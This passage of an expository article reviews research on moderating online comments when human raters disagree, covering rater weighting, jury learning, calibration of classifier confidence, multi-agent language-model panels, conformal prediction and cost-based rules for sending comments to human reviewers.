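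The researchers then trained three models. The first learned from majority labels and was right on 80% of the posts on which the raters agreed, but on only 58% of the disputed ones. The second learned from the raters' split and gave almost the same result. The third predicted 106 annotators separately and averaged the predictions, which raised accuracy on agreed posts to 83% and lowered it on disputed posts to 55%. But when it was wrong about a borderline post, its average confidence was only 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the first model.

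Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training can't fix the problem and that dataset makers should change how they collect labels. The advice about labels is sensible, but the test is harsh on the models because each correct answer was the majority vote of three people. If 60% of a population would call a post hateful and the rest offensive, a random panel of three returns "offensive" about 35% of the time, and a model that correctly predicted the population's majority label would be marked wrong each time.

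The paper concedes that three raters are also too few to show whether a lone dissenter had a different standard or misread the post. There is some evidence against misreading. The raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels, and in 73% of the pairs who chose different labels for a border post, the highlighted words overlapped substantially. But the dataset doesn't record who the raters were, so the minority votes may or may not have come from the people the posts attacked, and the "minority values" of the title are an interpretation.

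### Weighting the raters to match the readers

The least controversial correction is to make the pool of raters resemble the population it is supposed to represent. Pollsters do this by giving each respondent a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose the insulted voters are 20% of the site's readers but only 10% of its raters, and the raw objection share is about 0.24. Giving each of these voters a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight of 0.89 restores the share to 0.30, which would change the verdict at a threshold of 0.25.

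Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, applied the same idea to training data by copying the labels of under-represented raters. Using 3,000 real tweets, they simulated two equally large groups, one more easily offended than the other. One training set had six labels per tweet from the tolerant group and three from the sensitive group, so they duplicated the sensitive group's labels.

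For offensive language, models trained on the lopsided pools predicted the objection share with more error, and the error grew with the gap between the groups. Duplicating labels removed nearly all of the extra error. As in the Instagram experiment, accuracy barely reflected the difference. For hate speech, which was much rarer, the correction didn't help on the full set of tweets, though it looked more promising on the tweets raters disagreed about most. The simulation also built in a known difference between two known groups, whereas the operators of a real site have to guess which traits matter and find out how common they are among readers.

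Weighting can't supply opinions that nobody collected. If only two of the site's hundred raters were insulted voters, each of their ratings would have to count ten times, and one careless click would move the objection share by ten percentage points.

### Choosing a jury

Weighting by population counts every reader equally. A site may instead want to give extra weight to the people a comment insults. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), the deployer sets the weighting explicitly by describing who should fill the seats of a jury, twelve by default, and the system predicts how such people would judge a new comment. *Who Decides?* (Stanford HAI, 2022) gives the example of a parents' forum that might ask for a jury of twelve with eight parents and equal numbers of women and men.

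Parents, or women, don't all think alike, so Gordon and colleagues model individual raters instead of groups. Their dataset contains 107,620 comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 scored each comment for toxicity from 0 to 4. The model predicts a rater's score from the text of the comment, the rater's traits and what it has learned from that rater's earlier scores. A film recommender works similarly, predicting a viewer's opinion from the film, the viewer's past ratings and the tastes of similar viewers. However, a recommender can usually also use other people's ratings of the same film, whereas nobody has rated the new comment yet.

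To reach a verdict, the system

1. draws raters at random who fit the description of each seat;
2. predicts each juror's score and averages the scores;
3. repeats this for 100 juries;
4. takes the median of the 100 averages.

This "median of means" hardly changes if the model is badly wrong about a few jurors, but it offers little protection against an error that affects most of them.

The system also shows how often juries of the same composition would have disagreed. Suppose the news site gives six of twelve seats to the insulted voters, and each juror either objects or doesn't. If jurors vote like random members of their groups, most of the jury objects in about 31% of cases, most of it accepts the comment in 39%, and the remaining 30% are ties. The median jury is tied, so the rule for ties decides the outcome. A site that blocks at exactly *t* = 0.5 removes the comment, although the average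 share of objecting jurors, 0.49, would have left it up.

Modelling individual raters made predictions of their scores much more accurate. A standard classifier that ignores who is rating missed individual raters' scores by an average of 0.90 points on the five-point scale. Adding only the raters' group traits reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual histories reduced it to 0.61. The gap in error between groups also narrowed. The standard classifier's error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, while the jury model's was 0.65 and 0.62. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a newer system that matches or beats jury learning, with its clearest advantage on safety data on which raters seldom agree.

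### What moderators did with the choice

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord and Reddit, to compose a jury for a hypothetical platform. The moderators saw sample comments and filled twelve seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analysed only 16 juries because two moderators had used the option "other" to mean "anyone".

The original pool was 74% White. The juries had 2.9 times its share of non-White members and 31.5 times its share of non-binary members. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted.

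On average, these juries changed 14% of the standard classifier's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. The comments whose classification changed tended to be more divisive, with two random raters disagreeing about them 46% of the time, against 37% for the rest. The jury model was also much better than the standard classifier at predicting the ratings of the people the moderators had chosen, with an average error of 0.62 against 1.05.

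We can't credit all of the 14% of changed verdicts to the choice of jurors. The standard classifier was a different model and also reflected a different mix of raters, so some verdicts may have changed just because the jury model predicts better. Running the jury model with the original mix of raters would have separated the two effects. The moderators were also answering a survey, so we don't know whether they would have kept their juries after seeing the results on their own communities.

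Three of the moderators said they chose a group's number of seats based on whether they expected its members to agree with other groups about what is toxic. This reason is more troubling because it is close to choosing jurors for their votes. On the news site, an editor could reserve seven of the twelve seats for the insulted voters to get the election comment removed, or five to keep it up, and could call the jury balanced either way.

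Gordon and colleagues accept that a deployer could deliberately leave out a relevant group, or use the jury to avoid blame for a decision. They want deployers to publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders try other compositions in a public copy of the tool. Affected people could then contest the choice, much as lawyers in American courts can challenge the exclusion of jurors on grounds such as race. The software can also find the smallest number of seats that would have to change to reverse a verdict. If the election comment's jury has two seats for the insulted voters, roughly their share of the pool, five more seats must go to them before the average reaches 0.5.

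Publishing the jury's composition would expose a crude attempt to rig the result, though it wouldn't settle whether the deployer had any right to choose the jury. Publication works better if the deployer commits to a composition before seeing the comments. The system allows juries that vary with the subject, such as more women for comments about women, and the deployer could set that rule in advance too. Without such a rule, someone can adjust the jury for each comment until it gives the preferred answer. The original procedure doesn't let the deployer choose the jury, but it is no more neutral, because its jury is whoever happened to label the data, and usually nobody publishes who they were.

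### How much a trait reveals

Assigning seats by trait changes verdicts only as far as the trait predicts people's views, which it usually does poorly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, studied three datasets with many raters per item. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in raters' answers to the same item. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

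The invented example is far more polarised than that, because being one of the insulted voters explains about 30% of the variation. If it explained 6.2% and the share of the pool that objects stayed at 0.30, about 53% of the insulted voters and 24% of everyone else would object. If the two groups then had equal seats, the share would be 0.39, and the insulted voters would need nine-tenths of the seats to raise it to 0.5. But the measured figures are averages over many items, and an insult aimed at one group may divide people along group lines much more sharply than a typical post does.

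Other studies also give reason for caution about using demographic traits to predict ratings. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) notes that Orlikowski and colleagues found no benefit in 2023 from grouping annotators by one trait at a time, but it reports a substantial contribution from richer combinations of traits. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) found that describing the rater to an untrained language model made its predictions worse in five of six tests. Their own model used demographic traits only where the text alone left its prediction uncertain, and its gains were largest on contested comments, where the choice of jury matters.

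Attitudes can be more informative than demographic traits. In *Who and What?* (2026), the only two rater characteristics that consistently predicted toxicity ratings in every split of the data were how comfortable the rater was with seeing the particular item and how strongly the rater wanted it removed. Both are so close to the verdict that a deployer who selected raters by them would be choosing the outcome.

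The best reply to this objection is that a jury doesn't need to predict any one person well. Individual quirks tend to cancel out in an average, while a small difference shared by a whole group remains. When Wang and colleagues had language models reason about a rater's profile, accuracy for individuals hardly changed, but the squared error in the predicted share of the whole pool who would object fell by a third, from 0.191 to 0.128. Some of that gain may have come from less extreme guesses instead of knowledge about groups. Without profiles, the models estimated for 37% of the items that fewer than 10% of people would object. With profiles, they did so for 26% of the items, and the true figure was 17%. The improvement was also smaller for separate groups than for the whole pool, and a jury with reserved seats relies on the group estimates.

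### Letting the text select the raters

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, worry that whoever picks a jury will favour people who share their own views, or won't recognise whom a comment attacks. Their system selects the raters automatically. One model identifies the group a text may harm. Another predicts each rater's score from the text and the rater's demographic traits and answers to a short survey about life online. The system compares the predicted scores of raters in that group with the majority's view. If the two differ, it flags the item as possibly mislabelled or in need of a human decision.

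In the invented example, a correct prediction would flag the election comment because 80% of the insulted voters object, even though 70% of the whole pool do not. The system can make that prediction only if it identifies who "them" refers to, which the comment doesn't specify. If it guesses wrong, it could base the decision on the views of the other party's supporters.

On 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, the first model named exactly the right groups for 58% and at least some of them for 81%. The complete system predicted the target group's average rating on a five-point scale with an error of 0.59, against 0.76 for a model that ignored who was rating. That is a useful improvement, but the error is still more than half a point. Fleisig and colleagues say the approach may struggle with texts that set one group against another, where each side could claim to be the target.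 Automatic selection removes the temptation to adjust a jury for each comment, though someone still has to decide that a target's opinion should outweigh the majority's.

### Predicted jurors and the people they stand for

The members of these juries have never seen the comment they appear to judge. Raters who were paid to score some comments in a survey did not necessarily agree to vote on millions of others, and they can't change their minds, ask for context or refuse to take part. The system also needs raters' personal details, which may include race or sexual orientation, and detailed records could identify them.

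Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, make a broader case against replacing participants with language models. They reviewed 16 papers and products that proposed or tested such replacements, mostly to save time and money. They argue that the practice conflicts with representing people's interests, giving them power over the result, and understanding them through direct contact. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) warns that simulated members of an identity group may misrepresent the group and erase the differences within it. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) concludes from experiments that simulated people shouldn't stand in for the public in policy decisions.

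These criticisms concern language models that play the part of people. Jury learning starts from real people's recorded judgments, so the criticism about inventing opinions applies less to it. The criticism about power applies in full, because predicting more accurately what the insulted voters think gives them no more control over what the site does.

Defenders can reply that a site with thousands of comments a day can't assemble a panel of real people for each one, and that an ordinary classifier also relies on raters who never agreed to judge the comment. Prediction can also spare people some harm. Muhumuza and colleagues want targeted communities to label more of the content about them, but point out that this work repeatedly exposes people to slurs and threats. They ask for fair pay, clear warnings, mental-health support and a free choice about taking part.

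The need for personal data may be easier to reduce. Fleisig and colleagues found that a rater's race, the social media they used and whether they thought toxic comments were a problem together predicted ratings as well as a full demographic profile did. They also say that modelling is no substitute for including minorities when collecting data, and would use predictions to find the comments that a community's own members should be asked about. Under this approach, the site would treat the predicted 80% for the election comment as a reason to ask some of the insulted voters, and would count only their answers.

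## Deciding which items go to a human reviewer

So far the site has had two ways to handle the election comment, allowing it or blocking it. It can also defer, which means passing the comment to a human moderator. Suppose a review costs *H*, counting the moderator's time and the author's wait, and that the moderator's decision settles the matter. Since allowing has an expected cost of *Ap* and blocking one of *B*(1 − *p*), deferral is the cheapest of the three actions when

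*H* < *Ap* and *H* < *B*(1 − *p*).

Solving both conditions for *p* gives the review band:

*H*/*A* < *p* < 1 − *H*/*B*.

The site allows comments below the band and blocks comments above it. The band exists only if its lower edge is below its upper edge, which requires

*H* < *AB*/(*A* + *B*).

With *A* = 5 and *B* = 1, this limit is 5/6, or about 0.833. A review that costs 0.9 is then never worthwhile, even though it costs less than either mistake, because the better automatic action is wrong only some of the time. If a review costs 0.5, the band runs from 0.1 to 0.5. Blocking the election comment has an expected cost of 0.7, so sending it to a moderator saves 0.2.

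How much human review can reduce the expected loss depends on the comment's decision risk, which is the expected loss from the best automatic action. Decision risk differs from disagreement, measured here as 2*p*(1 − *p*).

| *p* | Disagreement | Best automatic action | Decision risk | Saved by review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | Allow | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | Allow | 0.50 | 0 |
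| 0.167 | 0.28 | Either | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | Block | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | Block | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | Block | 0.30 | −0.20 |

A comment that splits the raters evenly is at the edge of the band, so reviewing it saves nothing. Raters disagree as much about a comment at 0.7 as about the election comment, but reviewing the first loses 0.2, while reviewing the election comment saves 0.2. Decision risk is highest at the blocking threshold of 0.167, where five in six raters consider the comment acceptable. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5, and ranking comments by disagreement would give the same order as ranking them by decision risk.

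Review leaves most of the cost of mistakes in place. In the invented batch of 10,000 comments from earlier, 9,000 have a 5% chance of breaking the rule, 800 have a 30% chance and 200 have an 80% chance. The site would review the 800, and its total cost would fall from 2,850 to 2,690. Most of the remaining cost comes from the 450 violations expected among the 9,000 comments least likely to break the rule. Reviewing all 9,000 would cost 4,500 and prevent only 2,250 of harm. If the moderators can't handle even the 800, the site can rank comments by decision risk and review the highest first, which has the same effect as raising *H* until the moderators can handle the queue.

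### Chow's rule and its need for accurate probabilities

The idea of assigning a weight to a refusal to decide comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) weighted errors, rejections and correct readings, and sought the system with the best expected result. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) then described the optimal rejection rule, now called Chow's rule, and how to calculate the error rate from the pattern of rejections.

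*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class version in which every mistake has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of *c*, and the machine rejects an item when *p* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. This is the review band with *A* = *B* = 1. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends the rule to unequal losses. It requires two rejection thresholds to add up to no more than 1, the same form as the condition *H*/*A* + *H*/*B* ≤ 1 here.

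The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says they can't be known exactly in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes separate rejection thresholds for each class. But a judge only has to put each comment on the correct side of the band's two edges, even if the *p* it assigns is inaccurate, so a site can concentrate on checking the judge's calibration near 0.1 and 0.5.

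### What a model's confidence reveals

Many systems send an item to a human reviewer when the model's confidence is low. Yadav tested whether this finds comments that people disagree about, comments where a wrong automatic decision would carry a high penalty, or both. The audit used the penalties of 5, 1 and 0.5 and a commercial model, anonymized as System One. The model returns probabilities instead of text and costs about $0.000025 per comment.

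The test set contained 142,658 items from Civil Comments. About 25,000 were a random sample, and the rest over-represented comments that between 20% and 80% of raters had called toxic. For each comment, the model answered ten yes-or-no questions. One was whether the comment was toxic. Six were about particular kinds of toxicity, such as threats, insults and obscenity, and three were about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person.

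Yadav compared two ways to choose comments for review. One used the model's native confidence and picked comments whose main answer was closest to 0.5. The other picked comments whose six answers about kinds of toxicity were, on average, most uncertain. Yadav calls the second signal the decomposition-spread, meaning the spread of one judgment over several sub-questions.

| Signal | Finding disputed comments (AUROC) | Cost of mistakes and reviews |
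|---|---|---|
| Native confidence | 0.46 | 0.504 |
| Spread across sub-questions | 0.75 | 0.542 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.546 |
| Ideal ranking | 1.00 | 0.417 |

AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a random disputed comment above a random undisputed one. Yadav counted the quarter of comments with the most disagreement as disputed. The last column is the area under the curve of cost against the share of comments decided automatically, so lower is better.

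Native confidence was useless for finding comments that raters disagreed about. For example, the model gave one comment a 96% chance of being toxic when only 40% of raters had called it toxic. The spread found disputed comments much better, but using it to choose comments for review hardly reduced the cost compared with choosing at random. Native confidence reduced the cost more, but it achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over random choice, so Yadav overstates the result by describing it as close to the ideal.

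### A saving that depended on miscalibration

Yadav attributes native confidence's good result on cost to the model's poor calibration. Native confidence selects comments with a raw score near 0.5. If those scores matched the raters' objection shares, the comments wouldn't be worth reviewing at these costs. But the model's toxicity probabilities were far too high, differing from the raters' shares by an average of 0.25 on the whole set and 0.33 on the random sample.

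Yadav corrected the scores with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from raw scores to observed shares. After this, a raw score of 0.5 corresponded to a share of only 0.24. The corrected scores for the model's least confident answers were therefore close to 0.167, the threshold where decision risk is highest.

To check this, Yadav tried other rankings based on the corrected scores. Sending the comments nearest to the 0.167 threshold for review gave a cost of 0.504, the same as ranking by native confidence. Ranking by decision risk gave 0.505. Sending the comments with corrected scores nearest to 0.5 gave 0.554, which was worse than choosing comments at random.

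The cost advantage was therefore partly accidental, and a deployer can't count on it with another model or other costs. A raw score of 0.5 corresponded to the threshold for a cost ratio of about 3.2, fairly close to the 5 used in the main test. When Yadav varied the costs, native confidence beat the spread in all twelve combinations with a ratio of at least 3 and lost in the three with a ratio of 2. If a site recalibrated this model but still deferred comments with scores near 0.5, its reviews would become less useful. Yadav advises deployers with calibrated probabilities to rank comments directly by decision risk.

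Even that advice depends on how good the correction is. On the random sample, isotonic regression reduced the average gap from 0.33 to 0.13. That is still about a third of the width of the band from 0.1 to 0.5, so many comments could be wrongly placed inside or outside it.

### How far the audit generalises

The spread was less successful at finding disagreement on a smaller set of 435 comments, half of them toxic by majority vote. It scored 0.61 there, down from 0.75, while native confidence scored 0.56. Perspective's native confidence did better than its spread on those comments, 0.75 against 0.68, although Perspective had been trained on the same archive. Asking extra questions seems to help mainly when the model's native confidence is a poor guide.

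The questions also have to match the reasons people disagree. Yadav tried every set of three questions about kinds of toxicity, and all 20 sets scored higher than the set about sarcasm, coded language and targets, which scored 0.52. The toxicity questions used the same categories as the dataset's labels, so the dataset was an unusually easy test for them.

The result didn't replicate on a dataset from another source. Yadav ran the same questions on 7,599 items from Measuring Hate Speech. The model could still recognise hateful comments and was still overconfident, but the spread's AUROC for predicting disagreement fell to 0.52. Yadav suggests that questions about toxicity don't capture what people dispute about hate speech. That explanation fits the earlier results, but Yadav didn't write new questions for hate speech to see whether the signal would return.

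Yadav also compared the cheap model's ability to recognise toxic comments with that of 14 larger frontier language models. It scored 0.83, while the frontier models scored between 0.84 and 0.91, and the difference was statistically significant for only one of them. But the comparison used just 56 comments, so each score is uncertain by roughly 0.1 either way. Yadav acknowledges that this isn't enough to show that the models are equally good. The comparison also didn't test whether the frontier models' confidence would select better comments for review.

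### Simulated moderators who disagree

Another way to look for contested comments is to have several language-model agents judge each one. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, created five agents from one model by instructing each to focus on a different concern: harm, cultural and situational context, community norms, free expression, or the law. Each agent decided whether to keep or remove a comment and wrote a justification.

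Counting votes leaves out the agents' justifications, so Wawer and Chudziak converted each justification into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the average similarity between the five lists. They treated the agents as agreeing if at least four reached the same decision, and used a separate set of 200 comments to choose the cut-off for similar reasoning. The two tests produce four states. The table shows how many of 1,000 test comments fell into each state, with the average disagreement among human annotators on a scale from 0 to 1.

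| State | Reasons | Decisions | Comments | Human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | Similar | Agree | 41 | 0.59 |
| Divergent agreement | Different | Agree | 197 | 0.34 |
| Convergent disagreement | Similar | Split | 127 | 0.81 |
| Divergent disagreement | Different | Split | 635 | 0.73 |

They most want to send people the comments in convergent disagreement, where the agents notice the same features but reach different decisions. In these cases, the agents may be giving different weight to the same values. If their reasons also differ, the comment may be unclear or lack context. The human annotators did disagree most about comments in convergent disagreement.

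The method had an AUROC of 0.72 for finding the quarter of comments with the most human disagreement. Counting votes scored 0.66, and a classifier trained on 200 comments with known human disagreement scored 0.73. The comparison with vote counting is a little unfair because five agents can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, and 762 of the 1,000 comments split 3–2, so a vote count couldn't rank those comments against each other. A measure based only on how different the justifications were scored 0.68, so combining votes and justifications helped, but only slightly.

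The four states also don't fit their intended uses very well. Wawer and Chudziak suggest that comments in convergent agreement could be decided automatically, but people disagreed more about those comments than about the ones in divergent agreement. There were only 41 of them, so this may be chance. Still, a site shouldn't treat a unanimous panel with matching explanations as proof that its readers would agree.

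The test used the same corpus on which Yadav's sub-questions failed. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the samples and the measures of disagreement differ, but together they suggest that some signals can detect disagreement about hate speech. The method with the better result takes more work, since it needs five written judgments per comment.

### Why agents' disagreement is not people's disagreement

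In Wawer and Chudziak's panel, the instructions create much of the disagreement. An agent told to protect free expression tends to keep a comment, and an agent told to prevent harm tends to remove it. When all five agents received identical instructions, the method no longer beat the measure based on justifications alone. A 3–2 split therefore shows that the decision depends on which consideration a moderator puts first, not that two-fifths of readers would object.

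Similar justifications don't prove that the five agents reasoned similarly. A language model can reach a decision and then write a plausible explanation for it, and the agents' explanations may resemble each other only because they all describe the same comment. The agents also share one model's knowledge and blind spots, so if the model doesn't recognise a coded insult, none of them will raise it.

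Wawer and Chudziak give an example that closely resembles the election comment, a post saying that "these people have completely lost touch with reality." The harm and community agents favored removing it, the free-expression and legal agents favored keeping it, and human annotators were sharply divided. The agents may have split because political speech conflicted with preventing harm to a group, or because context was missing, since nobody could tell who "these people" were. Wawer and Chudziak call convergent disagreement "the signature of irreducible value pluralism," but later say that their method can't determine why people disagree.

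The study tested whether the method predicts annotators' disagreement, but not whether professional moderators find the cases it selects useful. It also doesn't claim that the method reduces costs. With costs of 5, 1 and 0.5, a perfect detector of disagreement would put comments with *p* = 0.5 first in the review queue, even though reviewing them would not reduce the expected cost.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

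Conformal prediction identifies uncertain items with a statistical guarantee. The system gives a set of possible answers instead of just one. If the set contains both "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the site sends the item to a human reviewer.

Suppose the site holds back 999 labelled comments that it didn't use for training and wants its sets to contain the correct label at least 90% of the time. It then

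1. computes a score for each held-back comment, equal to 1 minus the probability the judge gave to the correct label;
2. sorts the scores and takes the 900th smallest, which might be 0.6;
3. for a new comment, includes every label whose own score is at most 0.6, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.4.

If the judge gives the election comment a 0.3 probability of being unacceptable, the set contains only "acceptable", and the site publishes it. A comment with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 gets both labels and goes to a moderator. The judge doesn't need to be calibrated, because the method sets the cut-off using the held-back comments.

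But this review band is centred on 0.5, as in the equal-cost version of Chow's rule, so it ignores the site's unequal costs. Given those costs, the site should have sent the election comment to review, or blocked it if no moderator was available.

If new comments come from the same source as the held-back ones, the sets are guaranteed to contain the correct label for 90% of all comments on average, but the error rate among automatic decisions can be higher than 10%. A set with both labels always contains the correct one. If 30% of comments get both labels, all of the permitted errors fall on the other 70%, and about 14% of the automatic decisions could be wrong.

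The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to harmful comments. If only 5% of comments break the rule, a system that allows everything is correct for 95% of them and meets the 90% target without catching a single violation. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, found this problem on 15 datasets in areas such as fraud, credit and medicine. With a 90% target, the standard method's sets contained the correct label for only 30.5% of rare cases on average.

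The usual remedy is to calibrate a separate cut-off for each class. This raised the figure for rare cases to 92.2%, but it also raised the share of cases sent to reviewers from 12.5% to 38.3%. Separate cut-offs also allow a band that isn't centred on 0.5, although its edges still depend on the permitted error rates, not the costs. Singh and colleagues add a rule meant to control cost, but their figures for it are hard to trust. One table reports a mean cost of 0.021 for a method that defers 72% of cases, which is possible only if a review costs less than 0.03.

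### When the raters dispute the label

All of this assumes that each held-back comment has a correct label. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, used the raters' majority vote as the label. They trained a model to predict both this vote and the raters' disagreement, using only the roughly one-fifth of comments in the Civil Comments archive that had at least ten annotators.

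The system sends a comment to a moderator if the conformal set contains both labels, or if the upper end of the predicted range for disagreement exceeds a limit the moderator chose. This separates doubt about the model's answer from disagreement among people.

The sets contained the majority label about 90% of the time, as intended. The model's best guess was wrong for about 41% of the comments sent to review because their set contained both labels. For the other 59%, a moderator who agreed with the majority would have confirmed the automatic decision. A review can still be worthwhile when the automatic action is probably right.

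Predicting disagreement was harder. In typical versions of the system, the 90% range covered about 0.64 of a scale from 0 to 1. The election comment has a disagreement of 0.6, so even a correct central prediction would have a range of about 0.28 to 0.92. When these versions flagged 85% of the comments above the moderator's limit, they also flagged about 56% of those below it. Another version flagged 95% of the comments above the limit and only 43% of those below it, but its ranges contained the true value just 79% of the time.

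The majority label for the election comment is "acceptable", so a set containing only that label counts as correct even though 30 raters object. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) avoids this by drawing labels from the distribution of expert opinion during calibration. If the site uses its raters' frequencies as that distribution, the election comment gets the label "unacceptable" in 30% of draws. The guarantee then covers the labels such raters would give, but the set may still not contain an answer that is right independently of them.

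Other researchers predict a range for the whole distribution, such as an objection share between 0.2 and 0.4 for a yes-or-no question. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) explains that, with a finite number of annotators, the guarantee depends on how their answers are combined. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) similarly explains that the guarantee covers the noisy shares the annotators produced, and that extending it to the true shares requires an assumption about how large the noise can be. The paper describes the idea that noisy data makes the ranges wider, and therefore safer, as an intuition rather than a formal guarantee.

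A range for *p* is useful for checking a judge, but a site that defers whenever the range overlaps the review band will defer too often. Suppose the expected objection share is 0.05 and the range runs from 0 to 0.15. Allowing the comment has an expected cost of 0.25, half the cost of a review, so the site's stated costs don't justify deferring even though the range overlaps the band.

### When the comments change

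Both conformal guarantees and tuned review bands depend on new comments resembling the old ones. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, tested what happens when they don't. They trained a hate-speech detector on English posts and used 738 others to choose a review band that required as few reviews as possible while limiting missed hateful posts to 5% and wrongly flagged harmless posts to 10%. The chosen band ran from 0.031 to 0.80.

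If the detector's scores were calibrated probabilities, these edges would imply that missing a hateful post is as bad as 32 reviews and wrongly flagging a harmless one is as bad as five. An upper edge below 0.80 might have met the target with fewer reviews, but the search covered no values that low. On the tuning posts, the system wrongly flagged only 7.3% of harmless ones, which suggests there was room to lower the edge.

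The researchers then used software to rewrite 3,017 test posts in a mix of Tamil and English, keeping the meaning as close as they could. The system changed its action on about 27% of the posts. It sent 29.7% to review, compared with 13.8% of the English versions, and the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from 6.9% to 10.4%. A remark that there is nothing bad about being a Muslim moved from review to an automatic flag. When the posts were entirely in Tamil, the system sent 63.7% to review.

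Missed hateful posts fell from 4.0% to 1.1% in the mixed-language versions, so the system would have seemed to improve to anyone tracking only those misses. Sending posts to review whenever the English and mixed versions led to different actions reduced both kinds of mistake, but raised the review rate to 35.5%. The test posts were machine-generated, so the rates on real posts may differ. If they are similar, people who mix languages will wait for a moderator more often than people who write in English, even when they say the same things.

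### Choosing what review is for

The formula for the review band assumes that a moderator resolves the disagreement and that the review adds a loss of *H*. This is a reasonable simplification if the raters lacked a fact that the moderator can look up, such as whom "them" refers to. It's less reasonable if 30% of readers will object to the election comment however much they know. The moderator then has the same two options as the software. Removing the comment still carries a loss of 0.7 and leaving it up still carries a loss of 1.5, so a review adds 0.5 without reducing either loss.

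Yadav treats escalation as handing the decision to someone with the authority to make it, which doesn't necessarily uncover a true answer. For a dispute about values, the reason to escalate must be that readers or the site want a person to make the judgment and answer for it. The formula doesn't include that benefit. A site that wants it should set aside reviewers' time for contested comments and choose those comments by how much raters disagree.

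Suppose the moderators have time for 100 reviews, and the site has 100 comments with an objection share of 0.167 and another 100 with a share of 0.5. If the aim is to reduce the loss from mistakes, they should review the comments at 0.167. That reduces the total loss by about 33 if the reviews settle them, while reviewing the comments at 0.5 doesn't reduce it at all. But if the aim is to have people decide the comments that most divide the public, the moderators should review those at 0.5. The site could divide their time between the two groups, but it can't create both queues from a single confidence score.

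The deployer therefore has to decide what review is for before choosing a signal or measuring whether it works. If review is meant to catch costly mistakes, the deployer has to check that it lowers total costs, including the cost of the reviews themselves. If it is meant to find contested cases, the deployer has to check whether real raters disagree about the comments selected. Yadav warns that if a site relies on raw confidence instead, its moderators may never see much of the satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language that most need human judgment.

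## What human review adds and what it costs

Sending the election comment to a moderator saves 0.2 if the moderator's decision settles the matter. But the moderator may simply be one more person from the pool of raters, 30% of whom object. Such a moderator removes the comment with probability *p*, at an expected cost of *B*(1 − *p*), and leaves it up with probability 1 − *p*, at an expected cost of *Ap*. Adding the cost of the review itself gives

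*pB*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*Ap* + *H* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*A* + *B*) + *H*.

With *A* = 5, *B* = 1 and *H* = 0.5, this comes to 1.26 + 0.5 = 1.76 for the election comment, compared with 0.7 for blocking it automatically.

Even free reviews wouldn't help. The expected loss of 1.26 is a weighted average of 0.7 for blocking and 1.5 for allowing, and an average is never lower than the smaller number. This holds for every *p* and every pair of losses, so a randomly chosen reviewer can never do better on average than the better automatic action. Review helps only if the reviewer has something the raters lacked, such as context, expertise or authority.

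### What a reviewer has to bring

Suppose the thread would show whom a comment attacks. A third of comments like this one attack a fellow reader, and 80% of raters who know this object. The other two-thirds are aimed at a party's voters in general, and 5% of raters object to those. The average objection rate is still 30%. A moderator who reads the thread and applies the site's cost rule blocks the attacks on fellow readers, at an expected cost of 0.2 each, and allows the rest, at 0.25 each. The average cost falls from 0.7 to 0.23, but the review costs 0.5, slightly more than the 0.47 it saves. If the judge can read the thread too, the site may get the same benefit without paying a moderator.

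Expertise matters when a rule has a correct answer and moderators know the rule better than the raters do. If the comment has a 0.3 probability of breaking such a rule, and a moderator errs with probability *ε* in either direction, the expected loss from review is 2.2*ε* + 0.5. Review then beats blocking only if the moderator is right more than about 91% of the time. At an error rate of 7%, the review band shrinks from 0.1–0.5 to about 0.12–0.34, and at 20% it disappears.

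Real moderators may not be that reliable. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) summarises two audits in which moderators judged comments from large Reddit discussion forums. Pairs of moderators disagreed about 23% of comments in one audit and 13% in the other, although the paper's introduction gives the lower figure as 16%. If each comment has a correct answer and moderators err independently, these rates imply that a moderator is wrong about 13% or 7% of the time, respectively. Reviewing the election comment would be worthwhile at a 7% error rate but not at 13%. Moderators' answers differed from what the forums had actually done for 28% of comments in the first audit and 26% in the second. These rates are averages over all the comments in the audits, and moderators probably disagree more about the contested ones that a site would send them.

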